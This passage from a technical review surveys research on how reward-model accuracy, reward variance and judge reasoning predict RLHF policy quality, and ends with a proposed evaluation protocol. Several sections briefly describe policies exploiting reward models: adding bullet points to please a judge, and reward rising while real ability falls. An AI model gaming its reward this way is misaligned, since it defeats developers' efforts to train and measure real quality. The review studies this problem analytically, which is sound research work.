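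How well accuracy predicted the policy's performance depended on the choice of test pairs. For PPO, the most useful pairs combined a high-ranked response with a middling one, while for best-of-n they combined a middling response with a poor one. Wen and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, which pushes the policy hard towards high-scoring responses, so errors in ranking good responses matter more. Using more responses per prompt made accuracy more predictive, even with the same total number of responses. Taking the test responses from the policy's own starting model made little difference for PPO (0.65 instead of 0.61) and lowered the correlation for best-of-n to 0.64. On mathematics prompts, accuracy correlated at 0.61 with the best-of-n result but only 0.15 with the PPO result.

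Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models trained the best policies. Their reward models used Longformer, a small language model for long texts, and judged the relevance, factuality and completeness of answers to factual questions. Varying the length of training produced accuracies from 49 to 69 percent on relevance, 64 to 77 percent on factuality and 44 to 70 percent on completeness. They then used these reward models to train three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, with PPO. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range.

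There are several reasons to doubt that moderate accuracy itself helped. The policies were scored by separate reward models that were only about one percentage point more accurate than the best reward models tested, so scoring errors could have changed the policies' ranking. Chen and colleagues also looked for the best result among many runs. If most of the reward models had moderate accuracy, one of them would probably have produced the best run by chance. They attribute the pattern to overfitting, but they measured accuracy on test data, where an overfitted reward model would normally do worse.

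They also compared the rewards that the policies received during training. On relevance and completeness, rewards from the reward model that trained the best policy varied more than those from the most accurate one, but on factuality they varied less.

### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al.) shows how an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. The paper focuses on reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to one prompt.

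For example, suppose a policy can give only two responses to a prompt, A and B. It chooses A with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), where u is the difference between the two responses' logits, the numbers that a language model converts into probabilities. The average reward is p r_A + (1 − p) r_B, and its gradient with respect to u is

p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

When p is 0.5, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so the gradient is a quarter of the reward gap. If A is the better response and the reward model scores it 0.01 higher, the ranking is correct but the gradient is only 0.0025. With a gap of 2, the gradient is 0.5, or 200 times as large. The reward variance is p(1 − p) times the square of the gap, which gives 0.000025 in the first case and 1 in the second.

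A less accurate reward model can therefore improve a policy faster. Suppose there are ten prompts of this kind, each with its own logit difference, and the better response is better by the same amount on every prompt. A reward model that ranks all ten pairs correctly with score gaps of 0.01 moves every logit difference in the right direction at a rate of 0.0025. Another reward model ranks only seven pairs correctly but has gaps of 2, so it moves seven logit differences in the right direction at a rate of 0.5 and three in the wrong direction at the same rate. Its average rate is 0.2 in the right direction, so the policy initially improves 80 times as fast. With enough training, the more accurate reward model produces the better policy, because that policy comes to prefer the better response on all ten prompts and the other policy does so on only seven.

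Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. The time training needs to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. All else equal, dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this bound by ten. They also show that low variance makes the higher derivatives small, which prevents a small gradient from growing quickly once training starts.

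They also prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while some almost completely inaccurate one raises the true reward quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others, but ranks the rest wrongly. How well this kind of reward model works depends on how often the policy writes the high-scoring response. If it almost never does, its responses all get nearly identical scores and it learns slowly.

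These two results assume that the policy has a separate parameter for every possible response, and that training uses exact gradients and very small steps. Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. The results do not apply to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

### Tests of reward variance

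To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, and used the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The pairs contained the policy's own responses for some prompts and came from UltraFeedback for the rest. They also made a flattened version of the true reward, which kept the order of the responses but narrowed the gaps between their rewards.

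| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's own responses (%) | Accuracy, UltraFeedback responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

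They used RLOO to train a policy against each reward three times. The flattened reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the trained reward models improved the policy faster than the true reward did. With longer training, policies trained on imperfect rewards levelled off sooner, and their true reward sometimes fell.

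After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83, with accuracy on the policy's own responses at −0.28, and with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses at −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, at 0.94. These correlations appear to cover only six reward models, including the flattened one. That model has perfect accuracy but low variance, which lowers the correlation with accuracy.

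The five trained reward models don't show whether variance or accuracy on the policy's own responses explains why some worked better, because both properties rank the models in the same order. The evidence that variance matters independently comes from the flattened reward and the true reward. The table does show that accuracy on responses the policy didn't write can be misleading, since the reward model with the highest UltraFeedback accuracy of the five was the least accurate on the policy's own responses.

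Razin and colleagues trained several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed between policies and was not always the most accurate. The least accurate on RewardBench, a Gemma 2B model, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it increased its own scores the most, but because it was inaccurate, it did not increase true reward the most.

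With more accurate reward models, the policy also tended to reach a given true reward with less divergence from its starting point. In these experiments, variance mainly affected how fast the policy moved, and accuracy affected how much of that movement raised the true reward.

### What reward normalization changes

Reward variance depends partly on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by 200 would turn a gap of 0.01 into a gap of 2. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before training. The flattened reward still had less than half the variance of the true reward, because rescaling didn't restore the gaps between likely responses to the same prompt.

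For instance, a reward model's scores might have a standard deviation of 2 over a whole dataset, mostly because some prompts get higher scores than others. Four responses to one prompt might score 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3, a variance of 0.025. Dividing every score by 2 gives the dataset a standard deviation of 1 but reduces the variance for this prompt to about 0.006.

GRPO changes the argument more, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. With two responses to a prompt, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 2. If the small gap is reliable, the policy can learn from it as quickly as from the large one.

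Low variance can still do harm under GRPO, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies any random error in the scores along with the real difference. GRPO also can't learn from a response it doesn't sample. If the reward model gives a higher score only to a response with a probability of 1 percent, a group of eight will contain that response less than 8 percent of the time. Razin and colleagues report that their theory's implications also hold for GRPO, although their main comparison of variance and accuracy used RLOO, which doesn't rescale the rewards for each prompt.

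The spread of the scores also affects the policy, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best attainable policy as halving β, the weight of the KL penalty. A new representation objective could therefore improve a policy just by widening the score gaps between the policy's likely responses. A developer could get some of the same benefit by rescaling an ordinary reward model's scores or lowering β.

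### Best-of-n, PPO and shared lineage

The largest comparison is from the Allen Institute for AI. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark and tests whether scores on it predict policy performance. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them previously unpublished questions from chatbot users. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The sixth domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one without large gaps between the right answers' scores.

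Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-n sampling, with 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. This is strong evidence, partly because the reward models were numerous and varied widely in quality. It also fits the theory that best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks responses.

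PPO gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged each policy's scores on nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies that scored about the same as the DPO version. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint over several settings. This may have hidden differences between reward models, since a policy that over-optimized later in training would still have been scored at its peak.

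Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse than this. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same pretrained base as the Tulu policy but different fine-tuning. Changing the weight of the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Performance dropped less when a reward model had trained only on Skywork data but PPO used prompts from the Tulu preference data. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own policy model instead of downloading the reward model.

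They didn't test why a shared lineage helps. A reward model might be more accurate on the kind of response its base model tends to write, or its scores for those responses might vary more. Measuring accuracy and reward variance on the policy's own responses would help distinguish these explanations. A shared lineage isn't essential in every pipeline, since Rufus-Air's much larger policy improved when trained against a reward model built on Qwen3 8B.

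### Judges with equal accuracy and different policies

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an explanation before choosing between two responses, so researchers can examine its reasons as well as its verdicts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two such models, the general-purpose Qwen3-14B and the specialized RRM-32B. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each preference pair and checked whether each reward model's explanation gave the same main reasons.

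| Measure | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 (%) | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 in pairs (%) | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Accuracy, Preference Proxy Evaluations (%) | 65.2 | 65.1 |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 (%) | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, RewardBench 2 (%) | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, Preference Proxy Evaluations (%) | 36.9 | 62.4 |

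Lai and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B policy with Qwen3-14B as the judge and another with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily for both, but on tests of mathematics, coding and general ability, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. If a judge prefers the empathetic answer in a pair because it has bullet points, its verdict is correct, but a policy trained with that judge can earn a higher reward just by adding bullet points.

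Lai and colleagues then trained their own judges. Training an 8-billion-parameter judge only to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7 to 89.2 percent, but the policy trained with it averaged 57.6 on eight tests, slightly below the 58.1 reached with the untrained judge. Rewarding the judge only when both its verdict and its reasons were right gave almost the same accuracy, 89.8 percent, and a better policy, which averaged 59.7. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the policies averaged 59.1 when the judge was untrained, 59.4 when it was trained on verdicts alone, and 61.7 when it was trained on both verdicts and reasons.

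Across all their judges, accuracy correlated with the policies' average performance at between 0.22 and 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of pairs judged correctly and for sound reasons correlated with it at between 0.92 and 0.96. The comparison seems to include only seven judges, so the 95 percent intervals are wide. On HelpSteer3, they run from about −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy and from 0.68 to 0.99 for the stricter measure. Two of the seven judges had also trained on a reward almost identical to the stricter measure, so the high correlation partly reflects the success of that training. The contrast between Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B doesn't depend on this, but those two judges differ in size and training as well as in how sound their reasons are.

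A scalar reward model writes no explanation, so the nearest equivalent is an editing test like the one CausalRM ran on final answers.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) claim that a better choice of test pairs restores the link between accuracy and policy performance. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair are good, but only one meets the particular user's requirements. They used reward models to train a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and had a 32-billion-parameter language model judge its answers against the user's requirements. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy performance was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalized benchmarks.

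These correlations are based on only six reward models, from two families. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so chance could easily produce 0.37. Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are reliable because they measured each reward model's accuracy on about a thousand pairs per subject area. That makes the individual accuracies precise, but the correlation is still imprecise because it is calculated from only six models. Huo and colleagues' correlations between probe scores and policies have the same weakness.

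### Predicting a policy from existing policies

If a benchmark can't reliably predict the outcome of reinforcement learning, a developer might instead predict the policy itself. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, do this by combining policies that have already trained on other rewards. Their method uses the same formula as GRM's derivation, in which the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting model's probabilities by e^(r/β). If the new reward is a weighted sum of old rewards, with weights αₖ, then

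log π(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + Σ αₖ log [πₖ(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + constant

where π₀ is the starting model and πₖ is the policy trained on the k-th old reward. Suppose a policy trained for helpfulness makes a response four times as likely as the starting model does, and a policy trained for brevity leaves its probability unchanged. With weights of 0.5 each, the predicted policy makes the response twice as likely, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

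The developer needs the starting model, several policies trained from it, the new reward model and a small set of prompts with several responses each. The method then has four steps:

1. Score the responses with the new reward model and subtract the average score for each prompt.
2. Find the weights that best predict these scores from the existing policies' log-ratios, the logarithms in the sum above.
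3. Test the weights on held-out responses. The share of the variation in scores that they explain is called coverage.
4. If coverage is high enough, generate text by combining the models' next-token outputs with these weights, without any new training.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested PoEM mainly on versions of Qwen3-0.6B. For comparison, they trained a policy on each new reward in the ordinary way. When the new reward was a weighted sum of learned rewards, PoEM achieved between 78 and 108 percent of the trained policy's gain, and in all 11 cases its output probabilities were closer to the trained policy's than the starting model's were. On rewards computed by simple programs, PoEM's typical error was 19 to 28 percent of the gain, somewhat higher than the 12 to 17 percent from repeating the training with another random seed.

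Predicting the trained policy is harder when the new reward is not a weighted sum of the old ones. Three of the 23 predictions with adequate coverage failed badly, achieving less than half the gain and ending no closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. So did 15 of the 27 with low coverage. The most practical test used policies trained on five small Skywork reward models to predict the result of training on the family's 8-billion-parameter model. The prediction matched the trained policy's reward and was closer to that policy than a second training run was.

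PoEM can work with so few policies because training on different rewards often changes a model in similar ways. Twenty policies trained on different rewards varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. This might also help explain why so many reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment trained equally good policies.

PoEM can only recombine behaviour that earlier policies have learned, which is its main weakness for testing a new representation objective. It may miss a new way of exploiting the reward model, especially if the calibration set has no examples of it. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and haven't tested large models or long training runs. The combined policies trained offline with DPO also often reached the right reward without resembling the trained policy.

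### Predicting the effect of a changed reward model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, address a narrower question that needs less preparation. (This team is different from the one that tested SimCSE and SwAV.) They ask how a policy will change if a developer replaces one reward model with another. Their method needs only responses from the current policy and each response's score from both reward models. For a feature f, such as length or the number of headings, the predicted change is

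κ × average over prompts of Cov(f, Δr)

Here Δr is the new score minus the old one, the covariance is across responses to the same prompt, and κ is a constant that reflects the amount of training. Suppose four responses to a prompt have 0, 0, 4 and 4 headings, and the new reward model changes their scores by −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The covariance is 0.4, so the policy should start writing more headings. The same would happen if the new reward model gave higher scores for something that usually accompanies headings, rather than for the headings themselves.

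Wang and colleagues tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. They made eight altered reward models that placed more or less value on four style features, such as headings and lists, and a control trained in the same way without the alterations. They then continued training six versions of the policy against each of the nine reward models, for 54 runs in total. They had set their predictions before the runs. Two alterations made the policy's responses grow uncontrollably long, and they excluded these under a rule set in advance.

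For the rest, the method predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which its forecasts agreed across the six policies. It also explained 82 percent of the changes in headings, lists and length after 200 steps. Predictions based on the value the reward model assigned to each feature explained only 50 percent, mainly because they missed changes in length. For real replacements trained on more data or from another base model, the method explained 66 percent. It also worked with GRPO.

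Predicting quality was much harder. Wang and colleagues used the same covariance to predict the gap between the original reward model's score and a better "gold" reward. After 20 to 30 steps, the predicted order of the six alterations had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the observed order. By the end of training, at 200 steps, the correlation had fallen to −0.77, so the order had largely reversed. The same happened with GRPO. It also happened in a repetition where all the reward models began with the same spread of scores within each prompt, which rules out reward scale as the cause.

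A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the order observed at step 25 had also largely reversed by step 200. Late in training, the gap grew most where the policy had moved furthest from its starting point, especially after an alteration that lowered the reward for headings. But for the three real replacements, the predicted order still held at step 200. The evidence comes from one small policy and a narrow set of reward models, and other reward models define the gold reward. The method therefore seems useful for spotting early side effects of a new objective, such as longer answers, but it can't yet replace a full training run.

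### A test for a new representation objective

These results suggest how to test whether a new training objective for reward models improves policies:

1. **Train several reward models with each objective.** Only the objective and the random seed should differ, and the shared base model should preferably be the one from which the policy starts.
2. **Measure the scores on the policy's own responses.** Sample about 16 responses per prompt from the starting policy. Report accuracy on them together with the average reward variance, after putting all the reward models on a common scale. The covariance between the change in score and features such as length gives an early warning of side effects.
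3. **Train one policy against each reward model.** Keep the starting policy, prompts, algorithm and settings the same, and train for as long as the intended use requires. Save checkpoints throughout.
4. **Compare policies at equal divergence.** Estimate each checkpoint's KL divergence from the starting policy, then compare quality at several matching values as well as after equal numbers of steps.
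5. **Use an independent judge.** A program that checks answers is best where one exists. Elsewhere, use human comparisons or a judge model that doesn't share the reward models' training data or base model, and control for length.
6. **Add a control for the spread of the scores.** Rescale the ordinary reward models' scores so that their average variance within prompts matches that of the new ones, then train policies against these too.

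Using several reward models reduces the standard error more than repeating the policy training against one. Suppose that the policy's final accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 1 point when the reward model is retrained, and 0.3 points when only the policy training is repeated. The average of four policy runs against a single reward model then has a standard error of √(1 + 0.09/4), or about 1.0 point. With one policy run against each of four reward models, the standard error is √(1.09/4), or about 0.5 points.

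Comparing policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy shows whether a reward model guides training better or only moves the policy faster. After the same number of steps, one policy might solve 60 percent of problems at a divergence of 10 and another 62 percent at 20. If the second policy had solved only 58 percent when it was at 10, its reward model moved it further but produced a worse policy at the same divergence. Faster learning still saves computation, but a higher learning rate or a weaker KL penalty might provide it without a new training objective for the reward model.

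| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Better after equal steps, but not at equal divergence | The new scores move the policy faster |
| Better than the ordinary reward models, but not than their rescaled versions | The benefit comes from the spread of the scores |
| Better at equal divergence and than the rescaled versions, across several seeds | The new scores guide the policy more accurately |
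| Better early in training, but worse later | The policy learns to exploit the new reward model |
| Better according to a related reward model, but not to people or an answer checker | The judge shares the reward model's mistakes |

With four reward models for each objective, the full comparison takes 12 policy runs, including four for the rescaled control. Eight runs would be enough with GRPO, because it already rescales the scores for each prompt and the control would make little difference.
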